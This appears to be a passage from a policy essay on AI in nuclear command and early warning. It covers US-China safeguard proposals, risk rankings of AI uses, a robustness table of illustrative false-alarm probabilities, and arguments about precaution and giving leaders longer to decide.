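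International checks are still a long way off. Su and colleagues expect much of the practical regulation to happen within countries or in their dealings with contractors. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has any means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from an unofficial US-China dialogue, including a ban on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments don't use the same words for different levels of automation.

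The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Association is drawing up a list of such measures with the European Leadership Network and a research group at Berkeley. The European Leadership Network's project description, *Firebreaks*, says the partners will test the measures in tabletop exercises for the United States first, then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear powers. Exercises can show that a safeguard is impractical or that officers would bypass it, but they can't show that it lowers the risk to a particular figure.

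### Choosing without a reliable probability

Planners can make some decisions without knowing the probability of an accidental launch. The simplest method is to rank uses of AI by how directly a mistake could contribute to such a launch. More than 60 specialists did this informally at a meeting in February 2026, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They sorted possible uses into eight groups and thought that research and development might be among the less risky, while decision support could carry extreme risks. The report recommends starting with lower-risk work such as maintenance, helping to verify agreements and finding weaknesses in computer security. It also warns that tools approved for one job can gradually come to be used for more sensitive ones.

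The ranking is least certain in the middle. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning alongside predictive maintenance as an area where AI could improve safety and efficiency. But a planning tool may help write the options that a president sees, and language models can give different advice when asked the same question twice. Planning mistakes are also much harder to notice and correct than mistakes in a maintenance schedule. A ranking also can't show whether the safest use is safe enough.

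Robustness analysis tests how each option would perform if its assumptions were wrong. The next table applies favourable and unfavourable guesses to the same fault tree. In the favourable case, AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold and officers are no more trusting than before. In the unfavourable case, it only halves false alarms and officers accept 80% of those that reach them. With a shared model, the second sensor fails to refute 2% of false alarms in the favourable case and 30% in the unfavourable one. With separate sensors, it fails to refute 1% in both cases. The last row adds a rule that officers must judge the raw data before they see the AI's assessment, on the assumption that this keeps their acceptance rate to at most 20%.

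| Design | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI with a shared model | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 83 |
| AI with separate sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| AI with separate sensors and raw data first | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Separate sensors beat a shared model in both cases, so a planner can choose between those two designs without deciding which case is more likely. The choice between separate sensors and no AI is less clear, because the AI could make the risk four times higher. With the raw-data rule added, the worst result is no worse than having no AI. This conclusion still depends on the guesses, particularly the 20%, but researchers could check that figure in a simulator far more easily than they could check a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million.

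Worst-case analysis is a stricter version that uses only the last column. It can help planners choose between designs, but it can't help a leader choose during an alarm. Its results also depend on who decides which cases are plausible. An analyst who included an enemy able to fool every sensor would reject almost any warning system, with or without AI.

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce a new technology. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there may be no better case for applying it than AI in nuclear operations, because no existing model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers war games and exercises essential but not sufficient. He doesn't want to stop all use of AI, and he expects it to be valuable with little risk in areas such as warhead safety.

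The main objection to precaution is that the current system is not safe either. If AI could have caught a faulty chip or a stray test scenario, refusing to use it would leave the risk of similar false alarms in place. The specialists at the February meeting similarly observed that many risky uses of AI have counterparts that could lower the risk. Precaution is easier to defend when a state can learn something while it waits. For example, engineers could run new warning software alongside the old system for several years and compare the two, without showing the new software's output to duty officers. They would learn how the new software handled ordinary data and the occasional false alarm, but not how it would handle an attack.

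Of all the measures, giving leaders longer to decide depends least on forecasts about AI. More time affects three steps of the fault tree: the second sensor has longer to show that the alarm is false, officers can check more data, and the leader can wait. If it halved the probability of failure at each step, the risk without AI would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 80,000. Extra time would help whether a broken chip, a flawed model or an enemy's deception caused the alarm, but it would help less if the officers were all looking at output from the same faulty model.

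One panelist at the February meeting argued that slow, human channels such as diplomacy can calm a crisis because they delay the response. The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction. Its January 2026 "AI-First" strategy aims to speed up AI adoption throughout the military.

In its editorial, the Arms Control Association goes further and urges nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. If a president could not launch until a warhead had exploded, the last term in the fault tree would fall almost to zero, and errors in the other three would matter much less. A better model of AI would still not settle the dispute over the value of the prompt option.
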